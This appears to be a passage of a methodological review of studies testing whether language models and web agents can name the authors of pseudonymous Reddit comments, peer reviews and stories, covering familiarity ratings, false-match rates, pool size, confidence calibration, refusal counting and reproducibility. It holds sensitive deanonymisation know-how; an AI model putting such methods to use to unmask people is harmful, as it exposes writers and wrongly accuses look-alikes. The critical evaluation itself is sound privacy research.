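Desai and colleagues could not inspect the models' training data, so they gave each model only a writer's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that writer from 0 to 3. They asked twice and averaged the ratings. Because the model did not see the writer's text when giving the rating, the rating cannot simply reflect how recognisable the text was.

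The ratings predicted very well whether a model would name the writer. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 never named the writer correctly when it rated that person 0, but did so 76% of the time when it rated them 3, and its accuracy rose steadily between those ratings. Opus 5.5 showed a similar pattern on newly posted texts.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, writer rated below 1.5 | Opus 5.5, writer rated 1.5 or higher |
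|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.7% (1 of 135) | 56.3% (40 of 71) |
| Journal reviews, excluding the Nature family | 2.5% (22 of 890) | 29.4% (161 of 547) |
| Papers, using the best-known author | 17.6% (3 of 17) | 37.6% (38 of 101) |
| Reddit comments | 4.2% (35 of 840) | 43.6% (173 of 397) |

One model's ratings also predicted another's accuracy. When the researchers grouped the stories by Gemini 4 Argon's ratings instead, Opus 5.5 scored the same 0.7% and 56.3%. The ratings therefore seem to reflect how much public text exists by or about a person, rather than a quirk of one model.

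Familiarity ratings predict identification better than simpler measures of exposure. In a pair of Reddit accounts where Opus 5.5 identified only one, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time, while posting activity ranks the pair correctly 78% of the time. For ICML reviewers, the best measure apart from the rating was how often a person's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, a public collection of training text. Its correlation with Fable 5.2's success was only 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers and 0.11 for citations.

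Another experiment suggests that the models have learned something about how particular people write, or what they write about. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and a forum for each, and asked it to write two comments in each user's style. They then asked the same model who had written the imitations.

Of the 166 accounts that Opus 5.5 rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, it recognised 74 in at least one imitation. It recognised none of the 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. The model must therefore have stored more about some users than their names, though human readers might not find the imitations convincing.

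The results on unsigned texts show inference that depends on memory. The model works out who wrote a new text by comparing it with what it has learned about people. This puts prolific writers at risk even if they never publicly link an unsigned text to their name. People who have published almost nothing are at much less risk, because a model without web access has little to compare the text with.

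A low rating does not guarantee that an account is safe, however. Of the 126 Reddit comments that Gemini 4 Argon attributed correctly, 70 came from accounts it had rated below 1.5. The success rate for those accounts was only 6%, but there were many of them. A high rating can also mislead, for example if it is based on someone else with the same name.

A tester should therefore collect ratings for everyone in the sample and report accuracy at each level. If nearly all the correct answers come from writers rated 2 or 3, the average for the whole sample is a poor measure of the model's accuracy on people it doesn't know.

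### Who the Reddit figures describe

According to the paper's abstract, Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments from active Reddit users. It did so for 31% of all the comments in the test. The difference comes from how much each user had posted in the same forum over a year.

| Posts and comments in that forum, June 2025 to May 2026 | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
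| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

The 69% figure comes from 165 comments by very active users. The 2.1% figure is one correct answer out of 47, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 11%.

Even the overall 31% is weighted towards busy users, because people who comment more often are more likely to appear in a sample of comments, and may appear several times. Users with more than 200 contributions wrote 31% of the comments in the test but account for about 60% of the correct answers. When Desai and colleagues calculated accuracy for each account and then averaged the accounts, Fable 5.2's score fell to 24%. It named 26% of the 860 accounts at least once.

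The 31% average estimates how often the model can attribute a comment from this collection, while the 24% average is closer to the risk for an account in it. A forum where most people post rarely would have a lower average than either. For example, suppose 80% of the accounts had 1–50 contributions, 15% had 51–200, 4% had 201–500 and 1% had more. The success rates in the table would then give an average of about 18%.

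The sample also differs from Reddit as a whole. With Claude's help, the researchers chose 32 forums that were likely to contain long posts and kept only comments with at least 200 words of the user's own writing. Most Reddit comments are much shorter and would probably be harder to attribute.

Results also varied between forums. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums. Differences in how much the users post could also contribute.

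The correct answer in this test was always the username of the account that had posted the comment, so the test does not show that a model can identify the person behind an account or connect a throwaway account to its owner's main account. If quietlathe opened a new account to ask about her divorce, the correct answer would be the new username, which a model could hardly know. The researchers would have marked "quietlathe" wrong. They had also removed comments with sensitive disclosures, so the test contains few of the posts that people would most want to keep separate from their main accounts.

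The peer-review results are therefore more direct evidence that models can name real people. The Reddit results show that a model can recognise a regular poster in a familiar forum, which is a different ability even if it relies on the same kind of memory.

### Does it matter whether the model remembers?

To the objection that their models may have memorised Reddit or Hacker News, Lermen and colleagues reply that the models do better with more reasoning effort. They add that memorisation would not reduce the threat to privacy, because many social media sites are in the training data anyway.

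The first argument is weak because reasoning can also help a model remember. Desai and colleagues' evidence for this comes from three models and 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. The table shows how accuracy changed between the lowest and highest settings.

| Model's familiarity with the account | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% to 8% | 0% to 0.5% | 5% to 8% |
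| A little familiar | 8% to 38% | 11% to 34% | 28% to 40% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% to 85% | 61% to 76% | 57% to 64% |
| Very familiar | 88% to 89% | 76% to 88% | 71% to 82% |

More reasoning effort helped all three models most on accounts they rated as a little familiar, as we would expect if effort helps a model retrieve weak memories. Fable 5.2 gained almost nothing on the accounts it rated most familiar, presumably because it already recognised most of them. The result is tentative, since Fable 5.2 rated only 19 accounts as a little familiar, but it is enough to show that a gain from reasoning does not rule out the use of memory.

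The argument is stronger for some of Lermen and colleagues' experiments than for others. In their film-forum test, more effort raised recall at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5%. This gain more likely came from better comparison than from memory, since it is hard to see how remembering a username would help a model compare lists of films.

The evidence from matching LinkedIn profiles with Hacker News accounts is weaker. At 90% precision, recall was 55.0% with low reasoning effort and 54.2% with high, so the extra reasoning made no measurable difference. At 99% precision, recall rose from 36.0% to 45.1%, but the paper gives two figures for high effort at that precision, and they differ by more than this gain.

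Lermen and colleagues could make this test more informative by having the model rate its familiarity with each username and each person's name, then measuring the effect of reasoning separately for those it rates 0. A clear gain from reasoning in that group would be good evidence that the model was comparing the profiles rather than using memorised information about the people.

The second argument is right about the harm to anyone the model does identify. If a stalker learns quietlathe's name, the harm to quietlathe is the same whether the model memorised the name or inferred it. Memorisation can even make the harm worse, because she may have deleted the source page years ago but cannot delete anything from an existing model's weights.

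But the argument doesn't settle how many other people are exposed. Suppose the models remembered the published link for half of the people they matched in the LinkedIn experiment. For similar users who had never published a link, recall would then be closer to 27% than to the headline 54%, though the threat would still be serious.

The difference also affects what people and companies can do. Removing a public link can prevent a lookup, and keeping a site out of training data can stop future models from memorising what its users wrote. Neither would protect someone whom an agent can identify on the open web from the combination of their job, city and hobbies.

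None of the studies described so far isolates that last group. Desai and colleagues excluded lookup, but their models rarely named anyone they had no memory of. Ko and colleagues used invented records, which excluded both lookup and memory of the people, but the models had only ten candidates to choose from. A more direct test would give an agent web access, block every page that links the account to its owner, use posts newer than the model, and include only people whose names and usernames the model rates 0.

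## False matches, rare targets and large pools

In most of these tests, the candidates included the true match, but outside a test they often don't. Suppose someone looks for the owner of quietlathe in the membership list of a woodturning guild that she never joined. In a no-match query like this one, the true match is not among the candidates, so the only correct answer is to name nobody. A system that handles such queries badly will wrongly identify strangers, even if it scored well when every query had a match.

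### How rare matches lower precision

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision that takes no-match queries into account. It uses three rates:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall.
- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of queries with a true match for which the system names a wrong candidate.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of no-match queries for which it names anyone at all.

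The match prior, π, is the share of queries that have a true match. Out of *Q* queries, π*Q* have one, and they produce π*Q* × TPR right names and π*Q* × FMR wrong names. The other (1 − π)*Q* queries produce (1 − π)*Q* × FPIR names, all of them wrong. Dividing the right names by all the names gives precision, and *Q* cancels out:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

A tester can measure the three rates once and then calculate precision for any value of π. The table shows the results for an invented system with a TPR of 45% and both error rates at 0.5%, run on a million queries.

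| Queries with a true match | Right names | Wrong names, match existed | Wrong names, no match existed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 450,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 45,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 4,500 | 50 | 4,950 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 450 | 5 | 4,995 | 8% |

The system performs equally well in every row. As matches become rarer, it finds fewer correct names but still returns about 5,000 wrong ones for queries that have no match.

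The value of π depends on who is searching and for whom. It is close to 100% for a stalker who knows that his target posts on Hacker News, but tiny for someone who runs the same search on random LinkedIn members. LinkedIn has more than a billion members, so even if all 89,000 Hacker News users in the test pool had a profile, at most about one member in 11,000 would have a match.

Testers often can't establish π, but they can show its effect by reporting success in two ways. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes a test in which people acting as intruders looked for named individuals in a set of search records. It reports successes as a share of the suspected matches the intruders submitted, which is precision, and as a share of everyone they targeted, including people for whom they submitted nothing. The second figure is π × TPR,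 so a low value can mean either that the intruders missed people who were in the data or that many of the targets weren't in it.

### Do false-match rates carry over to ordinary users?

Lermen and colleagues see "no reason why a well-calibrated attacker should make more wrong guesses" about an average profile, even if recall is lower for ordinary users. They conclude that a name from their system is likely to be right in any setting.

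Precision can fall even if the rate of wrong guesses stays the same. In the Hacker News test, 54.2% recall at 90% precision implies a false match rate (FMR) of about 6%. If recall fell to 21% among less open users, as the older study of self-linked profiles suggests it might, and the FMR stayed at 6%, precision would drop to 78%, because there would be fewer correct matches for the same number of wrong ones.

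A bigger problem is that every query in that test had a true match, so the test measured the FMR but could not measure the FPIR, which may well be higher. Suppose the pool contains both quietlathe and another audiologist from Melbourne who turns wood. As long as quietlathe is in the pool, she outscores the other woman. If a tester removes quietlathe, the other woman ranks first and may score highly enough for the system to name her. With a rule that scores each candidate separately, removing the right answer can therefore only raise the chance of a wrong name. A language model that compares the whole shortlist might abstain when nobody fits, but measuring how often it does requires queries with no true match.

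The agent experiments offer a little evidence on whether the rate of wrong guesses is the same across groups. The agent named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users, 20% of the Reddit academics and 3% of the career posters. These figures don't support a constant rate, but the two Reddit groups are too small to prove a difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the academics runs from 9% to 39%.

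Lermen and colleagues could fill this gap in the Hacker News test without new data by removing each person's own account from the pool and rerunning the query. Narayanan and Shmatikov did something similar with Netflix records in 2008. Tournier and de Montjoye (2022), in *Expanding the attack surface*, used the idea to tune a system that recognises people by their habits. Given several weeks of a person's phone locations, the system picked out that person's earlier records from among those of half a million people 79% of the time.

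That figure assumes the person is in the dataset. Tournier and de Montjoye also reset the system's confidence scores for a 90%, 75% or 50% chance (π) that the person is in it. They removed true matches at random from the data they used to set the scores, then tested the system on new targets, some of whom were missing from the dataset. At each setting, 3.3% to 4.6% of the matches rated more than 95% likely to be right were wrong.

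A system can therefore stay reliable when some targets are missing, if it is calibrated for the right π. Tournier and de Montjoye suggest that an attacker could estimate π from, for example, a phone company's market share. Attackers seldom have such a figure for pseudonymous accounts, and a π of 50% is far higher than one in 1,000.

### One match in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues tested their system on Reddit histories split by date, running 5,000 queries with a true match and 5,000 without against 10,000 candidates. They then used the formula to calculate recall for different values of π. They report recall of at least 9% at 90% precision, even when only one query in 10,000 has a match. From this they conjecture that such systems can find some of the identifiable people even where almost nobody is identifiable.

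By the formula, that result requires an FPIR of about one in a million or lower. With a π of 0.0001 and a TPR of 9%, the system gives nine right names per million queries, so 90% precision allows only one wrong name. But the researchers ran just 5,000 no-match queries. A single wrong name among them would put the estimated FPIR at one in 5,000, 200 times too high, and precision at about 4%.

The reported result is therefore possible only if the system named nobody for any of the 5,000 no-match queries at the required score. In that case the estimated FPIR is zero, the last term of the formula disappears and π cancels out of the rest. The calculation would then give the same 9% recall whether matches were one in a million or one in a billion. The recall that Lermen and colleagues plot levels off at around 9% as matches become rarer because the test had too few no-match queries to measure a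 very low FPIR.

If a test finds no errors in 5,000 no-match queries, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.06%, or 600 wrong names per million such queries. This estimate comes from the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent queries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

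Lermen and colleagues report no interval for the FPIR, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06%. At that rate, with a TPR of 9% and one match in 10,000, precision is about 1.5%, or roughly 67 wrong names for every right one. The data are therefore compatible with any precision from about 1.5% to nearly 100%.

The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range. Without the no-match queries, even the simpler of the two methods in this analysis reached 38% recall at 90% precision, so the no-match queries must have forced the required score up until recall fell to 9%. The required score would then sit just above the highest score of any no-match query. A score set that way lets through, on average, about one in 5,000 new no-match queries, which again gives a precision of about 4%.

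In an appendix, Lermen and colleagues ranked all 10,000 queries by how similar their best candidate was, and the ranking was barely better than random at separating queries with a match from those without. This is compatible with the 9% result if about 450 people with very distinctive histories scored above every no-match query, while the rest were thoroughly mixed. But it is another reason for caution, because the result then depends on the very highest values of a score that is otherwise a poor guide to whether a match exists.

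The researchers left the strongest version of the system out of this analysis because it ranks matches against each other, so they could not recalculate its results for each π. They also note that its results would vary a lot when matches are rare. It might do better than 9%, but nobody has measured this.

A tester can calculate in advance how many no-match queries are needed to support a claim. The table assumes 9% recall, a target of 90% precision and no wrong names for queries that have a match.

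| Queries with a true match | Highest FPIR allowed | No-match queries needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.11% | 2,700 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 3 million |

By the same calculation, 5,000 error-free queries support the claim down to a π of about 6%, or one match in 18. Testing three million profiles with the web-searching agent would cost $3–12 million at the price Lermen and colleagues report. A more limited claim would need fewer profiles and cost less to test.

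### From 89,000 candidates to 100 million

A larger pool makes the task harder even when every query has a match, because it contains more people who resemble the target. Lermen and colleagues measured this on the Hacker News data by drawing smaller pools from the full 89,000 accounts, always keeping the right one. They then fitted a straight line to recall against the logarithm of pool size:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(pool size).

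Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore costs about nine percentage points.

| Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | Measured |
| 100 | 82.0% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | Measured |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | Measured |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | Measured |
| 1 million | 45.1% | Extrapolated |
| 10 million | 36.2% | Extrapolated |
| 100 million | 27.4% | Extrapolated |

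The line fits the measured points to within about 3.5 percentage points, but the last row is for a pool more than 1,000 times larger than any the researchers tested. Over a shorter distance, from the three smallest pools to 89,000 candidates, the same method predicts 48% recall, seven points below the measured figure. Other techniques have curves that bend the opposite way, so the method could overestimate their recall.

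In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) give the example of a technique that identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000, but might identify only 21% in a pool of 10,000. A straight line through the first two figures, with pool size on a log scale, would predict 61%. They compared several extrapolation methods on 476 accuracy curves and found that simple formulas, including log-linear ones, badly over- or underestimated accuracy in larger pools.

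Their own model has two parameters, one for how much identifying information people reveal and one for how unevenly that information is spread. It was much more accurate, but its errors were still large when extrapolating to much larger pools. For techniques that learn to match noisy data such as faces, movements or writing, its typical error was 10 percentage points when the measured pool was a tenth of the target size, and 23 points when it was a thousandth, compared with 29 points for random guesses. These errors are for accuracy when a match always exists, not recall at 90% precision, but they suggest that the figure for a million candidates is a reasonable rough estimate and the figure for 100 million is little more than a guess.

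How quickly accuracy falls as the pool grows depends on the technique. Rocher and colleagues found that one method of attributing texts to authors lost accuracy fast once there were more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. A face-recognition system declined so slowly that their model predicted it would correctly identify 62% of people among the whole world's population. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four known points from phone location data would single out 93% of people among 60 million. When people are matched by what they write about themselves, accuracy could fall quickly or slowly, and only tests on larger pools can show which.

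Two features of the Hacker News system could also make its results depart from its line. First, its later models receive only a shortlist of 100 accounts, so they cannot recover a match that the first stage has dropped. As the pool grows, more true matches will fall outside the first 100, unless the tester pays for a longer shortlist. Second, the smaller pools were random samples of active Hacker News users, so the line describes the effect of adding more people like them. A pool of a hundred million people from the general public would include many who look nothing like a programmer and are easy to rule out, but also far more programmers than the smaller pools.

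Large pools and rare matches also make each other worse. If each candidate has the same small chance of passing for the target, a pool 100 times larger will produce about 100 times as many false names for no-match queries at the same required score. The tester can raise that score, but recall then falls. Someone searching the whole internet would usually face both problems. Lermen and colleagues varied the pool size only for queries that had a match, and varied π only with 10,000 candidates. For Reddit, they extrapolate to about 35% recall among a million candidates. They say this figure needs "large margins of error", and it also assumes that a match always exists.

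### What a short list does

An investigator can also make the pool smaller. A public list of reviewers raised Fable 5.2's accuracy on ICML reviews from 55% to 76%. The list included the writers of only 84.1% of the reviews, so the model named about 90% of the reviewers it could have got right.

The other 15.9% were no-match queries. Desai and colleagues told the model that its answer had to come from the list, so for these reviews any answer that followed the instruction named an innocent person. In the formula, π was 84.1%, TPR about 90%, FMR about 10% and FPIR 100%, which gives the reported 76%. About two-thirds of the wrong answers came from reviewers who were missing from the list, and the rest came from confusing one listed person with another.

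Real candidate lists are rarely complete. A manager trying to find out who posted a complaint may give a model the names of everyone in the department, when the writer left last year or works in another office. A shorter list makes a correct answer more likely if the writer is on it, but it makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is. An investigator should therefore always allow the model to answer "none of these", and a tester should measure how often it does so when that is the right answer.

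The wording of the question also changes how many wrong names a model gives. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same 500 Reddit comments with two sets of instructions. With the detailed instructions from their main tests, the model gave 480 names, of which 181 were right. With a short, plain question, it gave 296 names, of which 157 were right. The share of correct names rose from 38% to 53%, but the model gave 24 fewer correct names. On 500 journal reviews, it gave 148 fewer names with the plain question, but only six fewer correct ones. Both samples contained more writers familiar to the model than the full datasets did, so the percentages don't apply more widely. Even so, a tester who changes the instructions has to measure the error rates again.

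### Can a model tell when it is right?

Filtering by stated confidence can remove weak answers. When Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time, and these answers included 80% of all its correct ones. Below 25%, only about 7% of its answers were right.

The same number means something different coming from another model.

| Model | Share of answers with confidence of 25% or more | Share of those that were right | Wrong answers with confidence of 80% or more, as a share of all answers |
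|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 87% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 76% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29% | 53% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27% | 53% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 52% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72% | 7% | 5.1% |

Fable 5.2 was underconfident. Its average confidence was 17.5%, but it was right 27% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was heavily overconfident, averaging 43% confidence while being right only 5% of the time. A confidence cut-off that works for one model therefore can't be relied on for another until someone has checked it against known answers.

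The 87% also depends on whose writing the model was given. It covers a mixture of newly posted stories, papers, journal reviews and Reddit comments, but not the ICML reviews. Many of the writers were familiar to the model. When Desai and colleagues ran the Reddit test five times, Fable 5.2 was right in every run for 93% of the comments by users it rated most familiar, but for only 0.4% of the 281 comments by users it rated 0 for familiarity. Texts by unfamiliar writers are close to no-match queries, because the model has little chance of producing the right name.

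Desai and colleagues do not break confidence down by familiarity, but their figures for Opus 5.5 allow a rough calculation. About 4.3% of all its answers were wrong but confident, meaning that it stated a confidence of 25% or more. The calculation assumes that this share was the same for writers it rated below 1.5 for familiarity, and that all its correct answers about them were confident. On those assumptions, its confident answers about these writers would be right 49% of the time on Reddit comments, 36% on journal reviews outside the Nature family and 15% on stories, compared with 76% overall.

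The first assumption may be too harsh, because a model that recognises nothing in a text may also be less confident, which would make its confident answers more reliable. Desai and colleagues already have the data to settle this, since they collected confidence and familiarity ratings for the same texts. A stricter test would use long comments from Reddit accounts that opened after the model's release. The model cannot have been trained on these accounts, so almost every name it gave would be a false match, and the share of names it gave with high confidence would directly measure the FPIR.

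### The person wrongly named

Acting on a false match harms someone who had nothing to do with the text. Desai and colleagues warn that reviewers could face retaliation from researchers whose papers they rejected, and that forum users could face harassment. A person whom a model wrongly names faces the same risks. None of the studies followed what happened to anyone wrongly named, so there is little evidence on how often this leads to harm.

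False matches are likely to be convincing, though, because a matching system picks people who resemble the target. The wrong person will probably share the target's job, city or field. If a model confuses quietlathe with the other Melbourne audiologist, anyone who checks will find that she does calibrate hearing aids and turn wood. She can't easily prove that she didn't write the posts, and the real writer has a strong reason to stay silent.

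The model's explanation may make matters worse, because it can consist almost entirely of true statements and still point to the wrong reviewer. Desai and colleagues extracted factual claims from four models' explanations for 2,000 ICML reviews and had Gemini 4 Argon check them with a web search. It found support for 96% of the claims it assessed. Yet across the full set of reviews, the four models had named the right person only 5–49% of the time.

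The mistakes may also fall repeatedly on the same people. Rocher and colleagues point out that an identification system that is right about 99% of people may consistently fail the same group. For models that name writers from memory, the likely victims are well-known people with a recognisable subject or style, as when Claude named Kelsey Piper as a possible author of her friend's messages. Someone like that could be accused of writing many texts by different people, each time by a user who has no way of knowing about the other accusations.

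## Repeating a result when models, prompts and data are closed

Outsiders can check very few of the figures in these studies. The researchers withhold much of what others would need to repeat the work, and the companies hosting the strongest models can change or retire them. Even with the same texts and the same model, a second team might get a different figure if it used different software to access the model or counted refusals differently.

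### What the researchers withhold, and why

| Study | Available to outsiders | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Outline of the method, redaction rules, prompts for summarising Reddit comments | The agent, its prompts and tool settings, the matching code, the processed profiles |
| Li | Two-step outline; Anthropic published the interviews | Prompts, code, names |
| Desai and colleagues | Prompts and code | The private reviews and the names the models gave |
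| Ko and colleagues | Code for InferLink | The evidence behind the ten AOL cases |
| Wen and Li | Description of how they built the interviews | The 822 interviews and the answer key |

Lermen and colleagues argue that their processed data consist of real people's profiles, and that releasing the code would make it trivial to attack truly anonymous accounts. Li gives similar reasons for describing the method only in outline. Both also defend publishing by arguing that anyone moderately capable could already carry out such an attack. If so, withholding the code stops few attackers but prevents nearly everyone else from checking the work. The case for withholding data is stronger, because an attacker can rewrite the code but would have to collect thousands of profiles again.

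ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study by Lermen and colleagues, and the University of Maryland's board approved the ICML analysis. Wen and Li had approval under an exempt protocol, a category for low-risk research. Because these boards assess risks to people and don't check results, their approval is not evidence that a figure is right.

Lermen and colleagues did not run the agent on truly pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit users, because naming them would itself be harmful. An exact repeat of the experiment would therefore provide no direct evidence about these users. The team did try to identify Anthropic's interview participants, noting that an earlier paper had already done so, but did not disclose the names.

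The ICML result is the hardest to repeat. One author, the former programme co-chair, ran every experiment on the ICML reviews and never shared them with his co-authors, so they could not compare the model's answers with the real names. About 800 reviews count as correct only under the more lenient name matching. The paper reports that an inspection found few false matches, but only he could have carried it out. The other authors had access to the reviews volunteers contributed, where Fable 5.2 had almost the same accuracy. That makes a serious error less likely, though a second person should still check the ICML scoring.

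### Has anyone repeated these results?

Anthropic's interviews come closest to a repeated result, because Li, Lermen and colleagues, and Ko and colleagues each traced some of the participants. This is good evidence that some participants are identifiable, but it doesn't confirm any particular identification rate, and nobody has compared the names each team found. The teams could give their lists to someone they all trust, who would report only how many names match. The larger study by Wen and Li is not independent of Li's, since Li worked on both.

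No outside team appears to have repeated the work of Desai and colleagues, whose paper is dated 1 December 2026. Gloire and Mitra (2026) ran a related experiment with two open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, they gave the models the titles and abstracts of scientific papers and asked them to pick each paper's last author from five names. Qwen2.5-72B was right 42% of the time and LLaMA3-70B about 40%, compared with 20% for random guessing. The result barely changed when the researchers shuffled the names, made the model's output slightly more random or stopped asking for confidence scores.

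This supports the finding that a paper's content points to its authors, but choosing among five people is much easier than naming an author without a list. The human comparison also looks unreliable. Twenty researchers judged five papers each and put the right author first only 11% of the time, well below random guessing. Luck would produce a score that low about once in 80 tries, so the scoring may have been flawed, for example in how it handled ties. This casts doubt on the fourfold advantage over humans that Gloire and Mitra report, but doesn't affect the twofold advantage over guessing.

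The oldest result has been the easiest to repeat. Ko and colleagues rebuilt the 2008 Netflix method and identified 98% of records from eight ratings each, close to the original 99%, though in a much smaller pool. They could do this because Netflix had released real subscribers' records, a kind of release that researchers now avoid.

### Counting refusals

Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through an API. To study the difference, Desai and colleagues ran 500 of the comments through both, once with their detailed instructions and once with a short question. For this test they disabled Claude Code's tools and replaced its built-in instructions with their own.

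| Instructions | Access | Names given | Correct names | Correct, as a share of names given | Correct, as a share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 50% | 29% |
| Detailed | API | 480 | 181 | 38% | 36% |
| Short | Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 65% | 4% |
| Short | API | 296 | 157 | 53% | 31% |

With the detailed instructions, Claude Code had higher precision than the API (50% against 38%) but lower recall (29% against 36%). Precision leaves out the comments that got no name, while recall counts them as failures. Reporting precision alone can be misleading, because the set-up with the highest precision, in the third row, identified only 22 people.

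Desai and colleagues used the API and dropped the 14 unanswered comments. Counting them as failures would lower the main Reddit accuracy figure only slightly, from 31.1% to 30.8%.

When a reply names no one, the model may have been unable to identify the writer or may have declined to. With the short question, 126 of the API replies stated that the model could not identify the writer, and 77 declined to name anyone. Through Claude Code, only 23 stated that it could not, and 443 declined. An inability to identify the writer is evidence about the model, while a refusal mainly reflects the safeguards around it. The two are hard to separate because most refusals on Reddit comments cited the harm of naming the wrong person, and that concern may partly reflect weak evidence.

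Lermen and colleagues did not separate refusals from abstentions in their interview test, where they report 9 correct names, 2 wrong ones and "22 refusals or abstentions". The agent identified 27% of the people it tried to identify if all 22 were abstentions, and 82% if all 22 were refusals. In their test on Reddit histories split by date, they dropped 83 users because a model refused to summarise their comments, citing inappropriate content. Counting those users as failures would lower recall by at most about one percentage point, but the dropped users may include people whom exposure would harm more than most.

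Some replies reveal who a person is without naming them. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, 989 replies named nobody, but 58% of those still described the subject in detail, including their occupation and institution. A tester who checks only for names would record all of these as safe.

A report should give separate counts of correct names, wrong names, refusals, "cannot tell" answers, and requests that the provider blocked. It should also name the software the tester used to reach the model.

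### Running the same test again

Fable 5.2's accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1% over five runs on the same Reddit comments, but the model gave the same answer every time for only 32.6% of them. Accuracy was stable because most changes replaced one wrong name with another. One run is therefore enough to estimate the model's accuracy on a large sample, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can identify who wrote a particular comment.

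An answer that stays the same across repeated runs is more likely to be right, but repetition alone can't confirm it. Of the 1,240 Reddit comments with five valid answers, 404 got the same answer each time. Those answers were right for 310 comments (77%, compared with 31% for a single run) and wrong for the other 94. Wen and Li relied on repeated runs to confirm their interview matches, though their error rate may be lower because they also required high confidence.

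Variation between runs matters more in small samples. Opus 5.5 scored 21.6%, 23.3% and 25.6% in three runs on 176 texts, a difference of seven texts between the lowest run and the highest.

Repeating a test on the same texts also doesn't show how much the result would change with different people. For the Reddit comments, the 95% confidence interval from sampling is about five percentage points wide, while the five runs differ by 1.2 points. Variation between samples can be much larger. In the Netflix test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5's success rate with two ratings per person averaged 53% over the three samples of users, with a spread of 19 points either way, so a study that drew only one sample could have reported a strong or a poor result.

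### How quickly results age

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only 48 days after Opus 5.5, and accuracy on the Reddit comments rose from 17% with Opus 5.5 to 31% with Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 ran at a higher reasoning effort, but that probably explains little of the gain. Raising Opus 5.5 from medium to high effort improved its accuracy by only half a percentage point on accounts it had at least slight knowledge of.

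Negative results are the most likely to become outdated. Of the 39 stories by authors with fewer than 100 Goodreads ratings, Opus 5.5 named the writer of one and Fable 5.2 named the writers of seven. A researcher who tested only Opus 5.5 could reasonably have concluded that such authors were safe from identification.

A reader also cannot update an old figure by a standard amount, because accuracy nearly doubled on Reddit comments but rose only from 49% to 55.5% on the ICML reviews. Models released around the same time also differ widely. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released a week after Opus 5.5, named the writers of 9% of the volunteers' reviews, compared with 41% for Opus 5.5. One model's failure is therefore weak evidence about other models of the same age, and even weaker evidence about later ones.

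Positive results last longer, because later models can usually do what earlier ones did. A repeat could still produce a lower score if developers add safeguards. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication and suggested making models refuse such requests more often. If a future model names fewer writers, the tester will need the refusal counts to tell whether it has become less able to identify them or is refusing more often.

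The test material also goes out of date. Comments that were new in autumn 2026 may be in the training data of models released in 2027, so a later test needs fresh comments chosen by the same rule. People can also become easier to find even if the model stays the same. Li points out that some interviewees described unfinished research, which may identify them once the papers are published.

### What researchers can share safely

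Scoring code is the easiest thing to release because it cannot be used to identify anyone. It contains the rules for matching names and handling refusals, and outsiders can test it on invented names.

Researchers can also publish results without the texts or names. Lermen and colleagues could release one row for each of their 987 LinkedIn queries, in random order, with the system's confidence score and whether its answer was right, wrong or missing. Anyone could then recalculate recall at each level of precision, which might explain why the paper gives both 33% and 45% recall at 99% precision. Each row could also include a broad group, such as low, medium or high activity, so that readers could adjust the results to other populations. Researchers should merge groups with only a few members, particularly where a list of participants is public, as it is for most ICML reviewers.

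Synthetic data are safe to publish if they describe nobody real, as in InferLink, where the people are invented. The AgentDoxx interviews are also synthetic, but each contains facts about a real person, so Wen and Li keep them private. They are designing a hosted service that would let other researchers run tests under controlled access.

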